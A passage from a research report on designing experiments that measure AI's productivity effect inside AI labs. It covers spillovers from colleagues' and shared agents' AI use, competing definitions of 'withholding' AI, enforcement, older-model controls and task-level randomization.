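The 42% figure overstates the extra difficulty for someone in Ana's position. It measures the total complexity of a codebase, which grows as people add code, some of it useful. When He and colleagues adjusted for each project's size and recent activity, Cursor's effect on complexity was about 9%. That is closer to the extra difficulty Ana would face in code of a given size, though she would also have more code to search.

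He et al. also found that a rise in code complexity or warnings led to slower development later. They doubt that this alone ended the early gains, because complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel them. Developers may have grown frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. If so, the projects are a small natural example of stock and flow, because they kept the code written with Cursor after developers gave up the tool.

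*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), a follow-up study of more autonomous agents, found a similar pattern. It split projects by whether they had already used an AI code editor. Where agents were the first visible AI tool, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 36% and lines added by 77%. Both measures barely changed in projects that had already used an AI editor. Complexity rose by 35% in the first group and 43% in the second, and warnings rose by 18% and 19%, though the increase in warnings was statistically clear only in the first group. Some measures had already begun to diverge before adoption, which weakens the causal claim.

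The damage may depend on how a team sets up its agents. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) checked the same projects for shared files that tell agents how to work, such as coding rules. Among projects where agents came first, complexity rose by 53% without such files and by 27% with them. Careful teams may be more likely both to write the files and to keep their code simple, so the files may not be the cause. If the files do help, Ana would benefit even without an agent, because she would inherit simpler code from colleagues who have one.

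Not all the evidence points toward a growing burden. Sawada, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 projects. Developers changed the agents' files about half as often in the first month, and bug fixes made up a smaller share of changes to those files over the whole study (12% against 17% for files created by people). This could mean that the agents' files were sound, but Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may also have avoided code they found hard to understand, or that some of the code may not have been in use. People made 83% of the later changes to the agents' files, so upkeep in these projects was still mostly human work.

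None of these studies measures what a researcher without AI gains or loses in a lab. Many of the comparison projects probably also used some AI, so the estimates describe the effect of adopting one more tool. The typical Cursor project had three contributors, and the agents dated from 2024 and 2025. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026), a plan for a large study of the longer-term effects on code quality, notes that these effects remain largely unexplored. He and colleagues think that companies with compulsory code review and dedicated testing might avoid some of the buildup. But review takes people's time, and Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that it took longer after companies adopted agents.

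## How does AI reach a withheld researcher through colleagues and shared agents?

Ana would still work among colleagues who use AI even if people had written all of the lab's shared code without it. Those colleagues answer her questions, send her code to check, post results that she reads and compete with her for machines. Some of the lab's agents also work for everyone at once, with no particular person using them.

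### Help from colleagues

Suppose one of Ana's training runs crashes with an obscure memory error. She mentions it at lunch, Ben gives the error message to his agent, and ten minutes later he tells her the cause, which would have taken her six hours to find. If Ana asked him to do this, it comes close to contamination, because Ben is using a tool for her that she isn't allowed to use herself. If he just answered her question the way he now answers most questions, neither of them broke a rule. In both cases, the company's access log (its record of who used which model, and when) shows a request by Ben, who may use AI as much as he likes. A ban on such favors would be hard to obey, since Ben can't set aside everything his agent told him last week.

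AI might also give Ben more time for his colleagues. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports a field experiment in which adoption made both kinds of network denser. The paper's theory is that AI frees time for collaboration and makes its users more valuable as sources of knowledge. HCL Review's *Grounded GenAI Rewires Work* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 316 employees in 42 teams. Specialists who had AI became more sought after, while generalists gained more in productivity. If Ben is such a specialist, Ana may get better answers from him and he may lose working time by giving them, and both effects would narrow the gap between the two researchers.

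Evidence from Anthropic suggests that the extra time may go elsewhere. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, call human attention the bottleneck for the output of the company's agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reports from their study that agents waiting for a person accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. While Ben helps Ana, several of his agents may sit idle, so helping her holds up more of his own work than it used to. Even so, the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, and technical staff who manage nobody spend 16% more, though the company has also been growing fast.

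Fiona Fung, who leads engineering for Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork teams, said that working with agents can be lonely (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees' work a 'lonely experience'*). The company added hackathons and lunches where people program in pairs and show each other how they use Claude Code. These lunches would do little for Ana, who can't use what she learns there until the experiment ends. Careless use of AI can also put people off working with a colleague. The Decoder reported a survey about low-quality AI output that workers pass to coworkers, in which 42% said they trusted the sender less and a third wanted to work less with that person. Help from colleagues probably raises a withheld researcher's output overall, but this evidence isn't enough to be sure.

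### More code to review

In most labs, a colleague has to approve a code change before it goes into the shared codebase. Suppose each researcher reviews five changes a week, at an hour each, and AI doubles the number of changes. Ana, who works without AI, now spends ten hours a week reviewing. Ben's agent does the first reading for him, so his ten reviews take four hours. Compared with a lab without AI, Ana has lost five hours and Ben has gained one, but the experimenters would count the full six-hour difference between them as AI's benefit.

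Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, looked for this kind of burden in open-source projects owned by Microsoft. They studied the launch of GitHub Copilot, an early tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Its technical preview began in June 2021 and supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. Using a difference-in-differences design, like that of the Cursor study, they compared 1,660 projects written mainly in the supported languages with 1,095 written in others, such as Java and C++, from July 2020 to July 2022.

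Projects in the supported languages had 17.7% more lines of code added and 4.3% more pull requests (proposed sets of changes that someone must approve) than they otherwise would have. For a given number of pull requests, contributors also had to make 2.4% more follow-up changes before approval. Xu and colleagues then followed 1,699 contributors and sorted them into four equal groups by how many commits each had made before the launch.

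| Contributors, by earlier activity | Commits | Pull requests | Reviews of others' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +43.5%* | +17.7%* | +1.0% |
| Second quarter | +11.8%* | +7.9% | +1.2% |
| Third quarter | −3.7% | +3.8% | −0.7% |
| Most active quarter | −19.3%* | +6.7% | +6.5% |

The asterisks mark changes that are statistically significant at the 5% level. Xu and colleagues conclude that AI let less experienced people contribute more and left the experienced core contributors to check their work. The core contributors also reviewed code in about 5% more projects, a statistically significant increase. The evidence for a 6.5% rise in the number of reviews is weaker (*p* = 0.086), with a confidence interval from about −1% to 14%.

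Reviewing probably can't explain most of the drop in commits. Xu and colleagues estimate that a core contributor did about 10 more reviews a year and made 164 fewer commits. A typical pull request by these contributors contained about six commits, so for reviewing to explain the drop, each extra review would have had to take as much time as writing nearly three pull requests. Their own pull requests didn't clearly decline, so they may have put the same work into fewer commits. Some of the drop may also be regression to the mean, because people chosen for an unusually busy year tend to be less busy in the next. The main equation for individuals has no separate term for how the busiest contributors in the other languages changed, which would have helped rule this out.

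Xu and colleagues also did not observe which individuals used Copilot. They believe that access during the preview went mostly to Microsoft and GitHub employees and to maintainers of popular projects, so many core contributors may have been using it, whereas Ana would have to read the extra code without AI.

A more recent case suggests that reviewers might not slow down. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows one company after it told developers to double their output with AI. Each reviewer then handled about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more of them than human review did, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment. The company did not have to undo or repair merged changes more often. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so we can't tell from the study how much of this AI caused. If Ana's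 colleagues start approving changes at a glance and she doesn't, she spends time on review that they save. If she does the same, she may let through bugs that only appear later.

### Who gets which work?

A manager who knows that Ben has AI and Ana doesn't will be tempted to give Ben the work that AI does well. Suppose their team has two data migrations, which take 20 hours each without AI and 2 with it, and two experiments to design, which take 10 hours each either way. If the manager gives Ana and Ben one migration and one experiment each, Ana needs 30 hours and Ben needs 12, so AI makes this mix of work 2.5 times as fast.

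A sensible manager would move Ana's migration to Ben. Ana then finishes one task in 10 hours and Ben finishes three in 14. Experimenters who count finished tasks would report that AI triples output, while those who compare hours would find that Ana works four hours less than Ben. The team is better off, but neither comparison correctly measures the effect of AI.

At Anthropic, work moves when AI can do it. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes a product design team that wrote short texts for the company's website until it started using AI for them this spring. The team then moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees with at least a year at the company were also 50% more likely to change departments in a given month of 2026 than in 2025. Job changes like these can take months, but a manager can reassign a migration the day after the experiment starts. The access log would record that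 Ben used his agent for the migration, but not that the task used to be Ana's.

### Finished results

Over a weekend, Ben's agents test forty versions of a training method and find that only three settings matter. He posts the results on Monday. Ana, who had planned two weeks of runs on the same question, reads them and has her answer in five minutes. Sharing results is much of the point of having a research organization, so a lab can't reasonably keep Ana from reading them. If AI doubles the rate at which her colleagues produce good results, she benefits throughout the experiment. Ben reads the same results, so, as with the faster data loader, the benefit could be large without changing the difference between him and Ana.

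Results can also do harm. If an agent's experiment has a hidden error, Ana might build on it for a month before anyone notices. Ben's agents might also answer her question a week before she does, which gains the lab a week but makes her own month of work look wasted. And there may be too much to read. According to Wilmers and colleagues, even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their own Claude agents produce. Unlike Ben, Ana can't have an agent summarize the results, so she has to choose what to skip.

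### Competition for computing power

Most experiments in an AI lab run on shared processors. For example, ten researchers might share a cluster that can complete 100 runs a day. Without AI, each researcher prepares 8 runs a day, and the cluster completes all 80. With agents, each can prepare 30, but if all ten have AI, the cluster completes only 100 of their 300 runs, or 10 each. AI therefore raises completed runs per researcher from 8 to 10, a ratio of 1.25.

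If only Ana loses access to AI, her nine colleagues request 270 runs and she requests 8, for a total of 278. If the cluster picks runs at random and drops whatever doesn't fit, about 36% of everyone's requests succeed. Her colleagues complete 10.8 runs each and Ana completes 2.9. The experiment gives a ratio of 3.75, the same as the ratio of runs requested per person. Ana completes fewer runs than she would in a lab without any AI, because her colleagues' agents request so many that the cluster drops most of hers.

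The outcome depends heavily on how the lab allocates machines. If each researcher had a quota of 10 runs a day, Ana would complete her 8 and her colleagues 10 each, and the experiment would give the correct 1.25. Real labs might do something in between, such as giving whole projects a budget or letting urgent runs go first. The crowding would begin on the first day in any case. It would be visible in the cluster's records of waiting times, but not in a model access log.

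### Field experiments on coworkers' access

Experiments on AI at work usually compare people who have it with people who don't, and few also test whether a coworker's access matters. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) did so for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into email, meeting and document software (a different product from GitHub Copilot). In a trial that ran between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms randomly gave the tool to about half of 7,137 employees and kept to that assignment for up to six months.

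Employees with access to Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, on average. Those who used it in at least half of the weeks saved an estimated 3.6 hours a week, or 31%. Time in meetings didn't change, even though people used Copilot more in meetings than anywhere else. Dillon and colleagues think this is partly because people can reorganize their inboxes alone, but need their colleagues' agreement to change how the team holds meetings, and most of those colleagues had no access.

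To examine this, they split the sample by the share of each person's close coworkers who had Copilot, identifying close coworkers from records of joint meetings, calls, messages and documents. Copilot reduced email time by 1.43 hours a week for people above the median share of 11.9%, and by 1.16 hours for those below it. Documents with several authors took roughly twelve days to complete, and Copilot shortened this by 54 hours in the upper half and 18 hours in the lower half. None of the differences between the halves was statistically significant.

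This is weak evidence that coworkers' access makes no difference. Even in the upper half, only 37% of close coworkers had Copilot on average, and many people there had just one such coworker. Some employees in the control group got licenses anyway, and most could use other AI tools. The study also measured time and activity in Microsoft's programs, not how much useful work people did.

More importantly, a split like this can't measure the spillover *c*, because it compares the direct effect of AI at two treated shares. In the simple linear model the direct effect is the same at every share, so Dillon and colleagues' test would show no difference whether *c* was 30 or −20. It could only detect a difference if AI helped its user more, or less, when colleagues had it too.

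Measuring *c* would require comparing people without Copilot who had many Copilot users around them with those who had few. The trial's data would allow that comparison, but the number of Copilot users around each person wasn't randomly assigned. Before the trial, the half with more Copilot users around them already spent 5.8 hours a week in Microsoft Teams meetings, compared with 4.6 for the other half, so any difference in their later work might come from their jobs rather than their colleagues' use of Copilot.

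In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on product ideas alone or with a partner, and with or without AI. Individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it. This suggests that Ben might use his agent for questions he once asked Ana, so she would be interrupted less but also learn less from him. But the experiment didn't give AI to only one partner in a pair, so it can't show how this would affect the other.

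*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) reports two randomized experiments in which exposure to AI changed the words team members shared, what they paid attention to, how they understood the task and how close they felt to one another. Ana might therefore pick up an agent's way of framing a problem by talking with Ben. It is unclear whether that would make her research better or worse.

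### Agents that nobody in particular uses

In all these cases, Ben or another colleague has used AI, and some of the effect has reached Ana. It's hard to say who the user is with a shared agent pipeline, a standing system of agents whose output many researchers rely on, whoever started it. One agent might restart crashed training runs overnight, another might check each proposed code change, and a third might write a morning summary of new results. The engineer who set up these agents may have left the company.

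Wilmers and colleagues found that by August, interactive agents at Anthropic (those that an employee directs) were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for the research organization alone. These ratios don't translate into output, because an hour of an agent's time is not worth an hour of a researcher's. But one person's access accounts for little of the total. At 19 to 1, a research group of 20 where everyone uses agents equally has 380 agent hours for each hour that Ana works, and taking away her access removes 19 of them.

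华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, points out that even these ratios leave out fully autonomous groups of agents. It says Anthropic's agents write tests, check code, maintain infrastructure and migrate codebases, among other jobs. Much of this is upkeep, which helps everyone who works on those systems.

It is even harder to say who is using Claude Tag, an agent that Anthropic released in June for the workplace chat program Slack. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee* that everyone in a company can share a single Claude identity. People in a channel can all see its work, redirect it and hand half-finished tasks to one another. In its "ambient" mode, it also posts updates and follows up on forgotten threads without being asked. Cat Wu, head of product for Claude Code and Cowork, told Nolan that it was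 already approving and incorporating 65% of the code changes that Anthropic's product team submitted.

Suppose Ben asks a shared agent on Monday why the lab's evaluation scores have dropped. On Tuesday his colleague Carla notices that the agent is examining the wrong model and redirects it. On Wednesday the agent posts the cause, a change in a dataset, and on Thursday it adds, unprompted, that Ana's current experiment uses the same dataset. Ana fixes her experiment and avoids a misleading result. At best, the log contains one request from Ben and one from Carla, and neither of them asked for the message that helped Ana.

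The experimenters could remove Ana from the channel, but she would then also lose touch with her human colleagues. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic's study describes private work in unlogged meetings and direct messages as "discouraged" at the company. A researcher outside the shared channels would be worse off than one in a lab that had never had AI, where people would have other ways to keep each other informed.

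Pipelines also complicate the model. The list *z* records which researchers have AI, and a pipeline that runs for everyone has no entry in it. Suppose pipelines add 20 units to each researcher's output in the lab where *c* = 30, so that

*Y* = 100 + 40*z* + 30*s* + 20.

With 90% of the lab treated, researchers with AI produce 187 and those without it produce 147, a ratio of 1.27. With everyone treated, output is 190. If the lab closed every personal account but left the pipelines running, output would fall to 120, a ratio of 1.58. The true ratio, which compares full treatment with a lab that has no AI at all, is 1.90. An experiment could therefore vary the treated share from 100% to zero and still miss the pipelines' effect, because they run in every condition.

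For each route, the table lists the likely effect on someone in Ana's position, how soon the effect would start, and whether it would show up in an access log.

| Route | Likely effect on the withheld researcher's output | Speed | Would access logs reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague asks an AI on their behalf | Positive | Minutes to hours | Partly: the request appears under the colleague's name |
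| Colleagues have more time to help | Probably positive, but negative if agents take up the time | Weeks | No |
| Colleagues produce more code to review | Negative | Days to weeks | No, but review records would |
| Managers move AI-suited work to colleagues | Either: fewer slow tasks, but perhaps fewer finished ones | Days to months | No, but task records might |
| Colleagues' finished results inform everyone | Mostly positive; negative if results are wrong or make a project redundant | Days to months | No |
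| Colleagues' agents compete for computing power | Negative | Immediate | No, but the cluster's waiting times would |
| Shared agents work for everyone | Mostly positive | Immediate where they already run | Rarely: the log may name whoever started the agent, or nobody |

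## What can "withholding" mean when AI is built into the tools?

Ana can get help from AI all day without opening a chatbot, so experimenters who tell her to work "without AI" have to decide which kinds of help to take away. A lenient rule leaves her with much of AI's benefit, but a strict one can make her work in a way that no researcher ever has.

### Five definitions and one ordinary Tuesday

There are at least five ways to define withholding. Each one in the table keeps the bans above it and adds another.

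| Definition | What it adds to the ban |
|---|---|
| No personal AI | Chatbots and agents that the researcher directs |
| No built-in AI | AI features of ordinary software, such as code completion, search answers and automatic code review |
| No AI by request | Work that a colleague's AI does on the researcher's behalf |
| No pipeline output | Anything produced by the standing agents that serve the whole lab |
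| Frozen codebase | All code added since the lab began to use AI heavily |

Suppose that one of Ana's training runs crashes on a Monday night during the experiment, and a shared agent restarts it at 3 a.m. On Tuesday morning, her code editor finishes several lines for her. At eleven she submits a change, and an AI reviewer points out an error before any colleague has looked at it. After lunch she asks Ben about a puzzling result, and he asks his agent. She runs experiments all afternoon with the data loader that Ben's agent wrote. In all this time, she never opens a chatbot or gives an agent an instruction.

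If the experiment bans only personal AI, Ana has followed the rule all day and counts as a researcher without AI. If it also bans built-in AI, she broke the rule when she accepted the first autocompleted line.

If the lab had switched off code completion and the AI reviewer for her, she would count as withheld under a ban on built-in AI, but Ben's favor would make her treated under a ban on AI by request. Even if she had not asked Ben, the run restarted while she slept would have violated a ban on pipeline output. And if the shared agent had skipped her run, the data loader would still have been off limits under a frozen codebase.

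### What each definition compares

If the lab bans only personal AI, the experiment compares researchers who direct AI with researchers who have only the AI built into the lab's software. This ban is easy to introduce, because the lab only has to close some accounts, and Ana's job stays close to normal. But the remaining features may replace part of what she lost. An editor that can complete a whole function from a one-line comment does some of an agent's work, and she will probably rely on it more once her agent is gone.

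A ban that includes built-in AI is closer to what most people would mean by working without AI. It compares researchers who use AI with researchers who don't, in a lab where nearly everyone else does, so it comes closest to measuring the direct effect. Whatever colleagues make or learn with AI still reaches the researchers under the ban. The lab also needs an AI-free version of each tool, which may not exist. If the only way to search the lab's documents is to ask a model, the ban also stops Ana from searching them.

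The lab could also ban Ana from getting AI help by asking colleagues, but this is hard to do without also depriving her of their own advice. The experimenters could tell her to take her questions only to other researchers without AI, but if they withhold AI from a tenth of the lab, nine out of ten colleagues become off limits. The comparison would then include the loss of those colleagues' advice in AI's measured benefit.

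Without pipeline output, Ana has to restart her own crashed runs and do without the morning summary of results. The experiment then compares someone who gets all the lab's AI services with someone who gets none but still runs AI-written code and reads colleagues' findings. Her job is unusual because the lab will have stopped maintaining the manual procedures that these agents replaced. A lab without AI might have someone on duty at night to restart runs, but this lab may not.

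The strictest option is to freeze the codebase, in an attempt to compare a researcher in today's lab with one in the lab as it was before AI. At Anthropic, the freeze would have to go back to about January 2025, the month before the company released Claude Code. Ana's code would be nearly two years old. It might not run on the lab's current processors or load its current models, and it would lack the improvements that people had since made by hand. She would still hear about findings that colleagues made with AI. If she studied the lab's newest model, she would also be studying something that AI helped to build.

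The invented lab where *c* = 30 can show how much the choice matters. With nine tenths of the lab treated, researchers with AI produce 167 units each, and the true whole-lab ratio is 1.70. Suppose 32 of the 40 units from a researcher's own access come from chatbots and agents, and the other 8 from built-in features. Suppose also that 2 of the 27 units from colleagues' AI come from favors, 8 from pipelines and 17 from AI-written code.

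The middle columns of the table assume that each ban removes only AI's help. The last two columns assume that the stricter definitions also disrupt Ana's work, through lost advice, missing tools and incompatible code, and that she loses 2, 4, 9 and finally 20 units as a result.

| Definition | Ana's output | Measured ratio | Output with disruption | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personal AI | 135 | 1.24 | 135 | 1.24 |
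| No built-in AI | 127 | 1.31 | 125 | 1.34 |
| No AI by request | 125 | 1.34 | 121 | 1.38 |
| No pipeline output | 117 | 1.43 | 108 | 1.55 |
| Frozen codebase | 100 | 1.67 | 80 | 2.09 |

Experimenters in this one lab could report that AI raises output by 24% or by 109%, depending on how they define withholding. If the bans caused no disruption, a stricter definition would give a better estimate. If they do cause disruption, the estimate rises past the true figure somewhere between the last two definitions, and the experimenters can't tell where.

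The stricter definitions also block mostly helpful spillovers. Ana still waits behind her colleagues' agents for computing power, and she may still have to review the extra code they produce. Under the strictest definition, a researcher could face many of the drawbacks of colleagues' AI and get few of its benefits, which is worse than working in a lab without AI.

### What does the withheld researcher get instead?

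Experimenters also differ in what they give the control group in place of AI. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described some studies that allow only basic internet search or software without AI, and others that provide human experts or alternative programs. One interviewee cited studies of Copilot, which came after tools that already completed code. An experiment that took away all code completion would therefore compare Copilot with something more primitive than the tools it replaced.

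In a lab, the biggest choice is probably whether Ana gets human help. A company without AI might have spent some of its current AI budget on engineers, so a fair substitute for her agent could be a few hours a week of an engineer's time. Giving her no substitute instead measures what she would lose if her access failed tomorrow. Both are reasonable to measure, but the two experiments could produce very different numbers.

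Paskov and colleagues distinguish between a control, the comparison group inside a study, and a baseline, the reference point for comparing results across studies or over time. Using the same rules for the control each time may not keep the baseline constant. Suppose a lab bans only personal AI and repeats the experiment every six months. If the built-in features keep improving, each new control group has more AI than the last, and the measured benefit could shrink while AI's total contribution grows. An interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem, because gradual changes in the reference point can hide a large change in what AI can do.

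The interviewees wanted clearer conventions, with experimenters stating which technology or way of working AI replaces and, where possible, using a standard control for each common setting, such as academic research. No such standard exists for AI labs. The five definitions could be a starting point if each study also reports what the researchers without AI received instead.

### Enforcing the rule

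Paskov and colleagues also collected ways to keep a control group away from AI and to limit spillovers:

- monitor what the control group uses, and remove people who break the rules
- offer an "amnesty" after the study, so that people can admit to using AI without a penalty and the experimenters can exclude their data
- keep the two groups apart, by scheduling them at different times or recruiting people from scattered places
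- hand out restricted laptops, or block AI websites on the network
- reward people for following the rules

These suggestions come from people who run such studies and were not tested in the article. Most of them suit a study where strangers work separately on a short task. A restricted laptop is fine for answering biology questions, but Ana needs the lab's code and computing cluster, which come with AI features. The lab would have to build and maintain a second, AI-free version of its tools for her. It could block chatbots on its network, but she could still use one on her phone.

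Monitoring works well for personal AI and fairly well for built-in features, since software can record each completion that a person accepts. It is much less effective at detecting favors, which appear under a colleague's name. An amnesty might help detect them if the experimenters also asked Ben what he had done for Ana. But excluding everyone who confesses can unbalance the groups, because those people may have had the hardest tasks.

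Separating researchers with AI from those without it would stop most spillovers, but it would also change what the experiment measures. Researchers in the same lab share projects, and Ana can't work a night shift for three months without losing the meetings and conversations her research depends on. Whole teams are easier to keep apart than individuals.

Several interviewees preferred good incentives to relying only on surveillance. But incentives can conflict, as Paskov and colleagues point out. Rewarding performance makes a study more realistic but also tempts the control group to cheat. Ana's manager could leave the months of the experiment out of her performance review. But Ana might then work less hard than Ben, and the gap between them would no longer reflect AI alone.

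### Work with no obvious AI-free version

All five definitions assume that Ana could do the same job without AI, only more slowly. This may no longer be true of much of the work in a frontier lab.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much of the company's AI research and development AI performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes the method. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 model development tasks from records of work in July, including Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people at the company carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated how automated it was.

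The ratings use a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement, through AI that assists, collaborates and leads, to AI that works with no human intervention. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person only supervises. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the step from collaborating to leading as a shift toward AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take.

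By August, Claude led about 26% of the measured work, and over 90% was at the collaboration level or above. None was fully autonomous. IT之家 also reports under 1% for February, apparently for the share that Claude led.

The 26% is the hardest part for an experimenter. Suppose Ana's job on Wednesday is to supervise twenty agents testing variations of a training method. Without AI, she has nothing to supervise. She could run a few of the tests by hand, manage a group of human assistants, or work on something else. Each choice creates a different control condition, and in none of them is she doing the same job more slowly.

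She may also study AI or use it as a research instrument. If she studies how a model responds to misleading questions, she has to send it questions, so the rule must distinguish between a model she studies and a model that helps her. That distinction is easy to draw here, but suppose a second model grades 10,000 of the answers. At a minute per answer, people could grade them in about 167 hours. Without AI, she would more likely test a few hundred answers or choose a different research question.

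Some developers in METR's later trial, outside the labs, also told METR that they attempted different types of tasks when they had agents, leaning toward what AI does well. If access to AI changes which tasks people choose, timing one fixed list of tasks misses part of the effect. A list from a world without AI leaves out projects that only AI makes practical. If the list comes from today's lab, Ana has to do by hand things that nobody would have tried without AI.

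Anthropic's figures show how the company does its research now, but they don't prove that a quarter of that research would be impossible without AI. If Claude led almost none of the research in February, people were presumably doing at least some of the same tasks with much less help half a year earlier. Claude also supplied the evidence and the grades, so any tendency to overrate its own role would affect the result. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measures from inside the company.

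A lab could still use the list of tasks to design an experiment, withholding AI only in categories where it assists or collaborates, since a person can more easily take over there. Working without AI would then be more natural, but the experiment would exclude the work where AI contributes most.

Another option is to skip the AI-free condition. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a collection of tasks, each with an estimated completion time for someone without AI. For example, a basic JavaScript interpreter might take a person 80 hours with the tools of 2022. For each new model, experimenters would time engineers doing the tasks with the latest AI. The post estimates that 50 tasks averaging an hour each would cost around $10,000 per model, and possibly ten times that for experts in a field such as AI research.

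This method is cheap and nobody has to give up AI, but the result depends on the estimate of how long the task would take without it. If an engineer finishes the interpreter in one hour with AI, and the job would have taken 50 hours by hand rather than the estimated 80, the true speed-up is 50x instead of 80x. METR found that people were poor at judging how long work would take them without AI. An estimate checked against real completion times from 2022 would be more trustworthy. A self-contained task also leaves out AI's effects through colleagues and shared tools.

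### Giving an older model instead of none

A lab can also give the withheld group an older model. Ana would still direct agents and delegate work, so her job would stay recognizable and she would have less reason to cheat or refuse to take part. A lab is well placed to run this comparison because it controls its own models and can keep an old version running unchanged. One practitioner in Paskov and colleagues' study saw a public model begin to refuse more requests after an update, which could ruin a three-month experiment.

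Experimenters may be able to hide which model a participant has. Participants always know whether they are using AI, so their expectations can affect the results. If two models shared the same interface, participants would have to guess which one they had, although experienced users might recognize a model by its speed or style.

METR's November 2026 pilot used this approach, randomly assigning participants either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and having them speed up a fine-tuning script. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

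This number measures how much sooner one group reaches a given level, which can differ greatly from how much better its work is at a given time. Progress on an optimization task often slows as people use up the easy improvements. Suppose, as an invented example, that the Opus group had made the script 3.8 times as fast after 4.4 hours and 4 times as fast after eight. If the Fable group reached 4 times after 4.4 hours, the speed-up would be 1.8, even though its scripts were only 5% faster than the Opus group's then. A different target could also give a different ratio.

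METR measured active human time, which suits the question of how much research one person can do. But this measure could favor a model that works longer between instructions, even if the whole project takes just as many days. METR also tested only one task, and its outcome was easy to measure. An agent can time a script, change it and time it again, but it has no such quick check when it helps choose a research question, so the speed-up may well be smaller on that kind of work. METR published the result as a research note, a format it describes as unpolished and less thoroughly reviewed than its research posts.

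To measure AI's total effect on the task, METR would also need to know how much Opus 4.6 helps compared with no AI. If Opus 4.6 makes people 1.2 times as fast, Fable 5 makes them about 2.2 times as fast as they would be without AI. If Opus 4.6 makes them 3 times as fast, Fable 5 makes them 5.4 times as fast. Experimenters could keep comparing each model with an older one, but the last comparison would still require somebody to work without AI.

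In June 2026, three days after Fable 5 was released, a US export control directive cut off access to it for 19 days, and developers around the world had to fall back on an older model. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Fable 5 was named in 82% of the first group's pull requests while they had access and in under 1% during the suspension, when most named Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scored about 11 points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of coding ability.

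Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to 4.3). Hua also examined five ordinary upgrades between models in 2026, involving 1,208 developers, and again found no clear gain, with a pooled change of −0.9 points (−1.9 to 0.2). Across six upgrades, developers who switched had 2.4% more pull requests merged per week than those who didn't, but the interval ran from −4.9% to 10.2%.

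These results measure something different from METR's 1.8, so the two don't necessarily conflict. The Fable users already got about 93% of their pull requests merged within a week before the model came out, so a better model had little room to raise the rate. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the person who opened the pull request also merged it 95% of the time, and most had no approval from anyone else. A merge in these projects is therefore weak evidence of quality. The older model was also stronger than the one in METR's pilot, and three days was hardly enough time for anyone to change how they worked.

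Hua's study shows how comparing against an older model can mislead a lab. A manager who saw a difference of 1.4 points might conclude that AI hardly matters, even though both groups had capable AI throughout. The comparison can also mislead if the lab updates the older model over time. If a lab compares each new model with the one before it and finds a 1.3-fold speed-up every time, the reported number stays the same, but the cumulative speed-up after five generations is 3.7-fold. Always comparing with the same old model avoids this problem, though the lab then has to decide whether to pair that model with agent software from its own time or with current software.

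Giving some researchers an older model doesn't remove spillovers either. In the lab where *c* = 30, suppose an older model adds 25 units to its user's output instead of 40, and adds 20 through colleagues instead of 30 if everyone uses it. If a tenth of the lab gets the older model, researchers with the new one produce 169 units and those with the old one produce 154, a difference of 15. But moving the whole lab from the old model to the new one would raise output from 145 to 170, a gain of 25, so the experiment underestimates the gain by 40%. Withholding AI completely from a tenth of the same lab gives a difference of 40 when the true effect is 70, an underestimate of 43%. An older model makes Ana's job far more natural, but in this example it barely reduces the underestimate.

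## What goes wrong when one researcher does some tasks with AI and others without?

Experimenters can withhold AI from tasks instead of people, so nobody has to give it up for months. Ana lists the tasks she plans to do, and a coin toss decides whether she may use AI for each one. The experimenters then compare how long she takes on tasks where AI is allowed and tasks where it isn't. Each person is compared with themselves, so it doesn't matter if Ana programs faster than Ben.

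This makes a small study much more precise. In an invented example, 16 researchers do 16 tasks each. Typical times differ by about 50% from one researcher to another, and by about 80% from one task to another. If the experimenters toss a coin for each researcher, the standard error of AI's estimated effect is about 27%. If they toss one for each task, it is about 10%. They would need around 116 researchers to get the same precision by randomizing people. (These figures assume that AI helps everyone equally.)

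Ana's tasks can affect one another, just as colleagues can. The no-interference assumption now requires that the time she needs for one task doesn't depend on which of her other tasks had AI. If it does depend on them, the effect is called carry-over.

### METR's two trials

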